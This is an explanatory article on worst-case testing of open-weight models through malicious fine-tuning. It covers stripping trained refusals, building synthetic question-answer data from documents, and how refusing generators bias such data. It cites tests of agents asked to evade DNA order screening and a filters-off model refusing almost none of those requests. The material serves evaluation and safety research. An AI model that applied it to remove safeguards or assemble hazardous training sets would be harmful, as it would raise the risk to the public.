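# Synthetic question-answer and reasoning data in worst-case tests of hazardous AI capabilities

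## Worst-case testing of open-weight models and its need for training data

A worst-case capability test estimates how dangerous an AI model could become if someone set out to make it dangerous. Evaluators run these tests chiefly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. They worry most about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The evaluator trains the model on material from the field, as an attacker might, and then measures what it can do. This training is called malicious fine-tuning. Few people have the expertise to write the training data it needs, and they are expensive, so evaluators also use synthetic data, which consists of questions, answers and worked reasoning that another model writes from papers, protocols and reports. The quality of that data strongly affects the test's results.

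### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the text it produces. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Users of an open-weight model have their own copies of the weights. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep the training data and code private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

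Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the desired output. A company that wants a model to answer customers in its house style might, for instance, collect a few hundred letters with good replies. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more probable, word by word. Reinforcement learning uses tasks and scores instead. The model might write twenty programs for the same exercise, which an automatic check runs and scores. Training then makes outputs like the passing programs more likely.

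Supervised fine-tuning needs complete written answers, preferably with the reasoning that leads to them. Reinforcement learning can do without the reasoning but needs questions whose answers a program or another model can grade. Software for both is easy to get. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta released its model with ready support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a public training library. Computing power and skill are bigger obstacles, since the largest open-weight models take a lot of both to run and even more to train.

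### What a test of the released model misses

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent. A refusal is evidence of what a model will do when asked, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do. An example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version scored zero on one test of written biology answers because it would not comply. A maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline.

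A score of zero would at least describe what most users of a closed model encounter, but users of an open-weight model can change the conditions under which it was measured. They can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model, and refusals trained into the weights are not much harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. When other researchers attacked defences designed to survive further training, the defences held for only several hundred training steps. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download.

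A test can come out too low because the model refuses to answer, or because the tester gave it too little help. Someone who cannot multiply two long numbers in their head may manage it with pencil and paper, and a model that fails in a single short reply may succeed with a calculator, a web browser or more attempts. Evaluators call the work of bringing out such abilities elicitation. For the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes for AI evaluation ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because they wanted to measure maximal capability. Fine-tuning goes further than these steps, since it changes the model itself.

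Evaluators cannot responsibly ask a model to help build a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works, so they use proxy benchmarks, which test related but less dangerous knowledge or skills. A biology proxy might give the model an ordinary laboratory protocol with a mistake in it and ask what is wrong, on the assumption that a model good at this could also help someone whose hazardous experiment had failed. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text. Such tests are safe to run and easy to score, but it is unclear how much a higher score reflects greater ability at the real task, especially when the evaluator has just trained the model on similar questions.

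Tse and colleagues say that standard tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". The second claim is too strong, because a fine-tuning run shows what one team achieved with one set of data, and another team with better data might achieve more. The result is still a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve, though a higher and more useful one. It can overestimate what a weaker attacker could achieve, because the evaluator may have had data, computing power or expertise that the attacker lacks.

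### Two aims of a worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training is meant to make a model comply with requests its released version would refuse, while domain-specific capability training is meant to increase what the model knows or can do in a particular field. An evaluator may want both, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

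The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, or to carry out offensive operations. There was little refusal to remove on those tasks, so the model's scores already reflected its ability. Anti-refusal training could not have shown whether training on security material would raise those scores.

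The aims also differ in how much data they need. Tse and colleagues note from earlier research that a small number of examples can undo safety training. Those examples are meant to make the model answer requests it would have refused, and they need not teach it any science. But a model that never learned a fact will not produce it, however compliant it becomes. Such gaps are becoming more common because some developers now filter hazardous material out of their pretraining data. Casper and colleagues describe filtered models that withstood thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, far more than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. To find out what knowledge an attacker could restore, the evaluator has to supply training material from the field.

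A model may also need training to use knowledge it already has. A model trained on many laboratory protocols can still be poor at working out why a particular experiment failed. Improving that skill takes examples that include a failed procedure, a diagnosis, and ideally the steps between them.

An attacker might be able to skip training and simply paste the relevant paper into the conversation. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. They know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field but has search tools can match a knowledgeable one on complex real-world tasks. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. The case for field-specific training is therefore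 strongest when no single document contains the answer, or when the user would not know which document to look for.

Training data may be the scarce resource for attackers who fine-tune open-weight models. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it an open question whether the difficulty of obtaining training data meaningfully hinders attackers. They also cite several studies in which the dataset's contents strongly affected how well adversarial fine-tuning worked.

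### Where the data can come from

The options are easier to compare in a harmless field, so suppose an evaluator wants to know how good a model could become at diagnosing cheesemaking problems.

The evaluator could hire cheesemakers to write the items. One might describe a batch with a poor yield and fatty whey, ask what went wrong, and explain that someone cut the curd before it had set. Such an item draws on experience that may not be in any book, and its author can vouch for the answer. But these items are slow to write, and a training set may need thousands of them. Qualified writers are also much harder to find in virology or exploit development than in cheesemaking.

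Existing question sets are free, and someone has usually checked them. But they were written to measure knowledge rather than teach it, so many consist of multiple-choice questions with a correct letter and no explanation. They also tend to be small. A set used for training can no longer serve as a held-out test (one on facts or tasks left out of training), which is a significant loss in a field with only a handful of good benchmarks.

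Raw documents are plentiful. If the evaluator continues the model's original training on cheesemaking manuals, the model will get better at predicting the text of such manuals, but it may or may not get better at using their contents when a user describes a spoiled batch. Reinforcement learning cannot use a manual directly, because a page of prose contains no question for the model to answer and so gives the evaluator no answer to score.

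Synthetic items start from the same manuals. A generator, the model that writes the data, might read that curd cut too early loses fat into the whey, then write a question about a disappointing batch, an answer, and the reasoning that connects the symptoms to the cause. It can do this for every page of every manual, at a small fraction of what a specialist would charge. The evaluator also controls the form, and can ask for short answers that a program can grade, long explanations, or the same fact in five different settings. Evaluators are drawn to the method by its low cost, volume and control over format, but they can combine it with other sources. The gpt-oss study, whose method the evaluation organisation METR reviewed, used synthetic items alongside existing question sets and sets built with experts.

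Synthetic data can make a worst-case test understate or overstate the danger. The generator may misread the manual, write a question with two defensible answers, or supply reasoning that does not support its conclusion. The target model, which the evaluator trains and tests, may learn these mistakes, and the test would then understate what better data could have achieved. Thousands of items from one generator also tend to resemble each other, and the target model can pick up their format and phrasing. If the benchmark has a similar format, the score rises more than the ability does, and the test overstates the danger.

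The training data used in a worst-case test may also differ from what attackers could obtain. A developer may be able to use a helpful-only model, which complies with requests the released version would refuse, to write material that most attackers could not get from a model of the same strength. Some attackers, though, may have records or specialist knowledge that the evaluator lacks. Evaluators therefore need to explain who could have made the data behind a score.

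### Open-weight models and published tests in late 2026

These questions have become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model called Ergo and compared it with its main rivals. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2, Ergo scored 74.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2. But Fable 5.2 did much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on scientific work, scoring 70.2 to 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science. It also scored 72.6 on Amazon's own set of ultra-long tasks, where the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5.

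In cybersecurity, Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI ranks Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on a combined index of tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 in July illustrate such a gap. One simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the older GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 cases.

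As long as closed models are stronger than open-weight models, an evaluator or attacker can use a closed model to generate synthetic training data for an open-weight one, provided the closed model does not refuse.

Published worst-case tests lag behind model releases. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. The only such model they knew of whose developer had reported results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release was gpt-oss. Their findings predate GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo. They also mention two recent toolkits for testing models under tampering, but found neither covers the full range of attacks, so results from different teams remain hard to compare. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 as its developer supplied it and report no fine-tuning.

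In a framework they wrote in November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI describe worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. They cite Z.AI's own staged release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners examined the model first and the public received the weights last. Staged release is a sensible precaution, but it does not replace a published result showing what the model can do after an attacker has trained it.

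The newer fine-tuning studies concern the smaller, specialised models that biologists use to analyse DNA and proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover harmful capabilities through fine-tuning even after developers have filtered the training data. A simple predictor attached to the internal states of the DNA model Evo 2 recovered some of these capabilities without fine-tuning. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports better results for protein models, where filtering weakened the targeted abilities and largely spared others, but the institute also warns that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. Both studies support testing models after modification. They offer less guidance on synthetic questions and answers, because these models learn from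 biological sequences, which evaluators can take from databases rather than create.

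## How a document becomes questions, answers and worked reasoning

In document-grounded generation, a generator reads a source document and writes training items whose answers the document supports. Each question must make sense without the document, because the target model won't have it when answering. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as mapping a document to a question and a reference answer, and its version adds a marking scheme for grading other answers.

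An evaluator could instead train the model on the document itself, without any questions. A generator could also paraphrase or summarize the document, which gives the evaluator more text but still no task. In some methods, a strong model makes up questions without a document and answers them from memory, and the target model learns to copy the answers. Such data can contain only what the strong model already knew, including its mistakes. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of biology questions by origin. Models wrote one set without research papers, others drew on web pages or university textbooks, and the paper's own 345,000 items came from about 78,000 research articles. The team chose articles partly so that a model could gain knowledge without relying solely on a stronger one.

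Grounding questions in documents also helps a worst-case test, because a recent or obscure paper may contain something that neither the generator nor the target model has learned. But the generator can still include knowledge from its training in an answer, so each item has to be checked against its source document.

### From a passage to a training item

Suppose the source document is this short passage:

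> Yeast makes the gas that raises bread dough, and it works more slowly in the cold. A dough that doubles in size in one hour at 26 °C takes about three hours at 16 °C. The cold does not kill the yeast, and the dough rises faster again if the baker moves it somewhere warm. Shaping the dough before it has doubled makes a dense loaf.

The generator first picks a fact, such as that the dough takes about three hours to double at 16 °C. It can make a mistake here by dropping a condition, such as the temperature. "Dough takes three hours to double" is false in a warm kitchen, so any question built on it would be faulty. The generator may also pick a fact too familiar to be worth asking about, such as that yeast makes dough rise. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions from Wikipedia for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and told it to choose only facts that a reader could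 not guess from the preceding text and that would not change over time.

A recall question asks for one fact and should make sense without the source passage. "How long does the dough take in the colder kitchen?" is unanswerable without the passage. A better version is "A bread dough doubles in one hour at 26 °C. About how long does it take at 16 °C?" Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) give a similar example of an ambiguous question, "Where was he born?", in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. Calderon and colleagues checked for ambiguity by putting each question to a model with web search. They dropped any question that drew several answers or a request for clarification, along with the fact it tested and everything else written about that fact. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts remained.

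A harder question joins two facts. "A recipe written for a 26 °C kitchen tells the baker to shape the loaf after one hour. She follows it at 16 °C and the loaf is dense. What went wrong?" To answer, the model needs both the doubling time and the effect of shaping too early. The generator can spoil the question by giving the answer away, as in "Why was the loaf dense when the cold dough had not had time to double?" *TRACE* (2026) describes a pipeline that joins facts from different documents and aims for questions that need at least two documents to answer.

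The answer to the dense-loaf question is that the baker shaped the dough too early, because it needed about three hours at 16 °C. The generator can link this answer to the passage by listing the sentences that support it, here the second and the fourth. *LongRLVR* (2026) uses such links for questions about long documents, and keeps only the question-answer pairs that a judge model rates above 9 out of 10 for correctness and relevance of evidence. Without the links, unsupported answers are easy to miss. A checker should catch "The cold killed the yeast" because it contradicts the passage. "She should have used more yeast" is harder to catch because it is sensible advice, but the generator supplied it from memory, since the passage doesn't mention quantities.

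Worked reasoning for the same item might run as follows. The recipe assumes 26 °C, at which one hour is enough for the dough to double. At 16 °C the dough needs about three hours, so it had not doubled after one. Shaping dough before it has doubled makes a dense loaf. Each step is based on the passage, the question or an earlier step.

Generators often write the reasoning after the answer. In an experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a teacher model received each question with its correct answer and had to summarise the steps from one to the other. It produced a usable explanation for 90% of 2,674 examples. This is an easy way to add reasoning to an existing question set, but a generator that already has the answer can make up steps that lead to it. If it is told that the dough takes three hours at 16 °C, it might write that every five degrees of cooling add an hour, so ten degrees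 add two. The arithmetic works and the answer is right, but the rule is made up. The same rule predicts five hours in a refrigerator at 6 °C, where bakers routinely leave dough overnight.

Filtering by the final answer does not solve this. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a method that generates reasoning backwards from the answer and keeps it only if it leads the target model to that answer. The five-degree rule would pass this filter. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports the same weakness in medicine, where models trained on another model's reasoning gave more accurate answers while their written reasoning got worse.

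The generator can also keep a failed attempt and correct it. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives the example of a rectangle with sides 3 and 2. A model multiplies the sides and gives the perimeter as 6. The generator keeps this answer and adds that 6 is the area, while the perimeter is the sum of all four sides, 10. This gives the target model an example of recovering from a mistake, although the generator again had the right answer before it wrote the correction.

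For troubleshooting items, the generator inserts one error into a sound procedure, and the target model has to find it. OpenAI used this form in its biology work on gpt-oss. From the bread passage, the generator might write "Leave the dough at 16 °C. After one hour, when it has doubled, shape the loaf." The answer is that one hour is too short. The generator can supply this answer without diagnosing anything, because it made the error itself. But the change has to be a real mistake. If the generator had changed a correct "about three hours" to three and a half, the bread would still turn out well, and the target model would learn to call a good instruction wrong.

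A generator can also make a question by hiding a step in a text and asking for the missing step. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) does this with a textbook explanation of why copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added. It hides the equation in which ammonia reacts with water to form hydroxide, then lists that equation among similar-looking wrong ones. A program can grade the choice, even though the original explanation was free prose. In noisier web text, some hidden passages were easy to infer from the surrounding sentences, so Lu and colleagues removed items that the target model always solved.

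Another model can check each item before it goes into the training set. In *TRACE*, the checker receives the question and the source documents but not the proposed answer. It works out its own answer, and the item is kept only if the two answers match. For the question about 16 °C, the checker should arrive at three hours. But because the checker has the passage, it can also answer "How long does the dough take in the colder kitchen?", so a question that makes no sense alone gets through. This needs a separate test without the passage. Li and colleagues check that each question stands alone, that its answer is faithful to the document and that the wording does not give the answer away. Their whole pipeline kept 71.6% of items. If two models misread a sentence in the same way, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

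### Three training objectives

Training on the raw passage minimises the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token, given the tokens before it. On the bread passage, the model learns to continue "takes about" with "three hours at 16 °C". The loss gives equal weight to tokens in phrases that nobody will ask about.

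Supervised fine-tuning on an item uses a similar sum, but only over the answer:

$$L_{\text{ans}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The question $q$ is part of the input, and its tokens don't count toward the loss. Any worked reasoning comes before the answer, and its tokens do count. The model therefore learns to go from a question to an answer, as a test will require. It also learns to imitate whatever the generator wrote, including the five-degree rule.

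Leaving the passage in the input during training can prevent the model from learning it. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, taught models invented news items through questions and answers, and found that placing the news before each question removed almost all of the learning. They attribute this to the model already finding the answer likely when the news is in its input, which makes the loss on the answer small, so training changes the model little.

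Reward training has the model write its own replies. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

where $(q,a)$ is a question and its answer key from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $o$ is a reply from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is the reward, typically 1 if the reply matches the key and 0 if it does not. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation.

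Suppose the model answers the 16 °C question eight times and two replies match the key. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two matching replies get about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the matching replies more likely and the others less likely. If all eight replies match, or none do, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Lu and colleagues found that a model already trained heavily on an existing set of 136,000 items could still learn from only about a quarter of them.

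Reward training can reinforce a right answer only if the target model already produces it at least occasionally. The model might guess a duration such as three hours, but it is unlikely to guess the name of an obscure yeast strain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses right-or-wrong rewards to improve recall of facts that a model may already store, and has the model answer without written reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rewards reasoning that helps a model recall facts without looking them up. An evaluator would probably have to teach missing facts first, through supervised training or training on raw documents.

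The answer key matters most in reward training because the item gives the target model only a question and a key. In supervised training, the model still learns from any sound steps that come before a wrong final answer. If the bread item's key were "one hour", reward training would score any faulty argument that reached one hour above every careful reply that reached three.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a mathematics model trained on wrong answer keys was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Random keys left the model worse than before training. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%. Some earlier studies had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right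 ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, and removed these before measuring the 8–10% gap.

Those wrong mathematics answer keys came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so it could easily earn rewards by repeating its own errors. The same might happen when an evaluator's generator and target model are closely related. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also warns that model-written labels add systematic bias as well as random noise. Human-written data can contain errors too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 items from a human-written set of database questions and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate.

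An answer key works well when the answer is something like "about three hours", but badly for a question like "What went wrong?", which has many good answers. For such questions, Li and colleagues use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model applies to each reply. A rubric for the dense loaf might give credit for noticing that the dough had not doubled, further credit for connecting this to the temperature, and a penalty for claiming the yeast was dead.

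They also compared the objectives, starting each time from the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same source documents. The average score over seven general benchmarks was 47.4 after further training on the raw documents, 49.7 after supervised training on the generated answers, and 52.7 after training with rubric rewards. Rubric rewards helped most with following instructions and answering health questions. The health benchmark is itself scored by rubric, so part of that gain may reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. On a broad test of knowledge, the supervised model scored slightly higher than the model trained with rubric rewards, at 50.6 against 49.4.

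### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model can memorize a document without being able to answer questions about it, so evaluators can't rely on training it on raw documents alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and asked about the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five versions per person, in different wordings and sentence orders, they answered 96.6% correctly.

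To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts off the models' internal states at different points in a biography. After training on single biographies, a classifier could not identify a person's employer until the word just before it, because the model had stored the employer as the continuation of a particular stretch of text. After training on varied biographies, the employer was available as soon as the name appeared. A question gives the name without the rest of the biography, so the model can answer only with facts attached to the name. The only partial exception was birth dates, which models trained on single biographies got right 33% of the time. This fits the explanation, since birth dates always came straight after the name.

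Similarly, a model trained on the bread passage might complete "takes about three hours" perfectly and still fail to answer a baker's question about a cold kitchen. Adding questions later may not help if the fact is badly stored, since fine-tuning on questions about half the people did little for the other half. Questions helped much more when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them with the single biographies from the start. With questions about half the people in the mix, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the rest.

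Evaluators, however, start from models already trained on large amounts of text, and these behave somewhat differently. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on biomedical abstracts. Its average score on biomedical questions fell from 44.2 to 41.7 when they prompted it without fine-tuning. When they first fine-tuned both versions on each task, the further-trained model scored 66.5 and the original 64.2. They concluded that the additional training had given the model knowledge but reduced its ability to respond to prompts.

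Their remedy was to follow each text with exercises, which they generated with simple text patterns rather than a model. For example, two sentences joined by "therefore" became a question about whether one implied the other. The exercises brought the prompted score back to 44.3, and adding general examples of instructions and replies raised it to 47.3. Combining the general examples with raw text gave only 44.8, so the exercises contributed to the gain. But each exercise directly followed the text it was about. Given what Park and colleagues later found about passages left in the input, the exercises may have taught the model more about answering questions than about biomedicine.

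In later experiments, models wrote the questions. Park and colleagues used 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. To answer one question, a model had to compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Larger models usually answered correctly when the news was in their input, but did poorly after training on the news alone. Training on questions and answers that the model itself had written nearly closed this gap in mathematics and coding, while training on paraphrases narrowed it much less.

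In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on real documents with an 8-billion-parameter model. They used companies' financial filings and Wikipedia articles on obscure subjects, and kept each synthetic training set at about 4 billion words. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | Wikipedia | Financial filings |
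|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Varied study strategies | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the document in the input | 65.9 | 44.4 |

For Wikipedia, questions and answers worked far better than paraphrases, but for the filings they worked no better, so their advantage depends on the material or the test. The best training data came from asking the model to devise ways of studying each document, such as drawing analogies or linking a fact to others, and then to use them. On the filings, even this worked much worse than pasting the document into the untrained model's input, which an attacker with the right paper could do.

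The most capable models have usually stored well-known facts already. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly.

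Wikipedia's facts are easier for a model to learn because many other pages repeat them in other words. A specialised laboratory method may appear in only one or two papers, which makes it more like the single biography. According to *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), models still need a great deal of data to learn from small specialised collections after pretraining.

A higher score after training on synthetic questions can mean that the model has learned new facts or that it can now recall facts it had already learned. Evaluators can partly distinguish these cases by first testing the original model, both with reasoning and with the opening of the source text as a prompt. If it can then supply a fact it otherwise misses, an attacker may need a better prompt rather than a training set.

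## Models without refusals as writers of the data

A generator may refuse to write questions about a paper on a dangerous virus. If it refuses often enough, the training set will lack the material that the worst-case test is about. Evaluators therefore prefer generators that rarely refuse. There are several kinds, and they produce different data.

### Kinds of generator

Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse hazardous requests and run separate filters that block inputs and outputs that look dangerous. A helpful-only model has neither protection. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, calls such a model "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

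A closed model with only its external filters switched off can still refuse requests, because its training has not changed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same model. One of SecureBio's tests asks an AI agent to get around DNA suppliers' order screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the share of these requests that each variant refused.

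| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as for public release | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test even with their filters off. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the drop. Two generators with their filters off can therefore still differ completely in what they will write.

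When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, its trained refusals are the only safeguard left. Some models have few refusals, or refuse very different amounts depending on the type of request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests but none of ten exploit development tasks. A request to write exam questions from a research paper doesn't sound malicious either, so a model may refuse it less often than its score on a refusal benchmark suggests.

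A strong helpful-only model should cover the source documents most fully. A model with its filters off but its trained refusals in place may skip some topics. An open-weight model that seldom refuses leaves fewer gaps, but it is usually weaker than the best closed models and may misread a difficult paper or write questions about trivial facts. Some helpful-only models still refuse occasionally, and some agree too readily with what they are told, which is a drawback when a source document contains a mistake.

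### How selective refusal changes a data set

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 documents and asks for five questions on each. Of the 5,000 questions, 1,000 concern sensitive matters and 4,000 do not. The generator refuses 60% of the sensitive requests and 2% of the others, which leaves 400 sensitive items and 3,920 others. The sensitive share has fallen from 20% to about 9%. In general, if a share $s$ of the requests is sensitive, and the generator refuses a fraction $r_s$ of those and $r_o$ of the rest, the sensitive share of the finished set is

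$$s' = \frac{s(1-r_s)}{s(1-r_s) + (1-s)(1-r_o)}$$

This loss is easy to overlook because the generator completed 86% of the requests, a higher yield than the ARES pipeline had after its checks. Running the generator for longer on the same mix of requests does not help, since only about 9% of the extra items will be sensitive.

If the generator refuses 60% of sensitive requests, the evaluator could send 2,500 to get the intended 1,000 items. But a generator is likely to refuse the most specific requests most often. For example, it might refuse 30% of general requests and 90% of specific ones. If the 2,500 requests were split evenly between the two kinds, the overall refusal rate would still be 60%, but only 125 of the 1,000 items would be specific. The target model would learn little of the detail that makes the field hazardous, and the test would understate what an attacker with a more compliant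 generator could achieve.

The 60% in this example is realistic. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 542 expert-written prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. At those rates, the sensitive share in the example would fall to about 8%. The comparison is rough because the BioTIER prompts are questions from a user, whereas a generator gets a document and an instruction to write questions about it.

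Refusal rates also differ widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. One model refused 0.1% of the prompts and another refused 94.6%.

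They also tried different wordings of the general instruction that precedes each prompt, using five models and a subset of the prompts. The refusal rate changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a generator's published refusal rate and have to count refusals in their own run, separately for each topic.

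Even those counts can miss some refusals. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that a minor rewording can change how models respond to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A generator asked for five versions of a question might therefore write two and refuse three. The fact would still appear in the data, but the target model might not learn it well enough to use. In the experiment with invented biographies, models needed several wordings of a fact before they could answer questions about it.

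Refusals may already have reduced the number of offensive security examples in a major model's training data, though the evidence is circumstantial. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but fell far behind the leading American models in the Chrome exploit test. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so training data built from Fable's answers would contain few examples of such work.

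The suggestion is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. In Amazon's comparison, closed models also led by a wide margin on very long tasks, where filters are a less obvious cause. Open-weight models may be worse at all long and difficult work.

### Vague answers

Outright refusals are at least easy to find and count. A generator can also write an answer that is polite, true and nearly useless, and some developers now train their models to do this. OpenAI's method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe and which the company used for GPT-5, scores each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

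$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed answer to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the operational details might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.5. Training therefore favours the general answer over both the detailed answer and a bare refusal, which is safe but not very helpful.

This behaviour is sensible in a public chatbot. Yuan and colleagues found GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than its predecessor, o3, on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But if such a model is used to write training data, it could fill the dataset with items that look complete but lack the details that matter.

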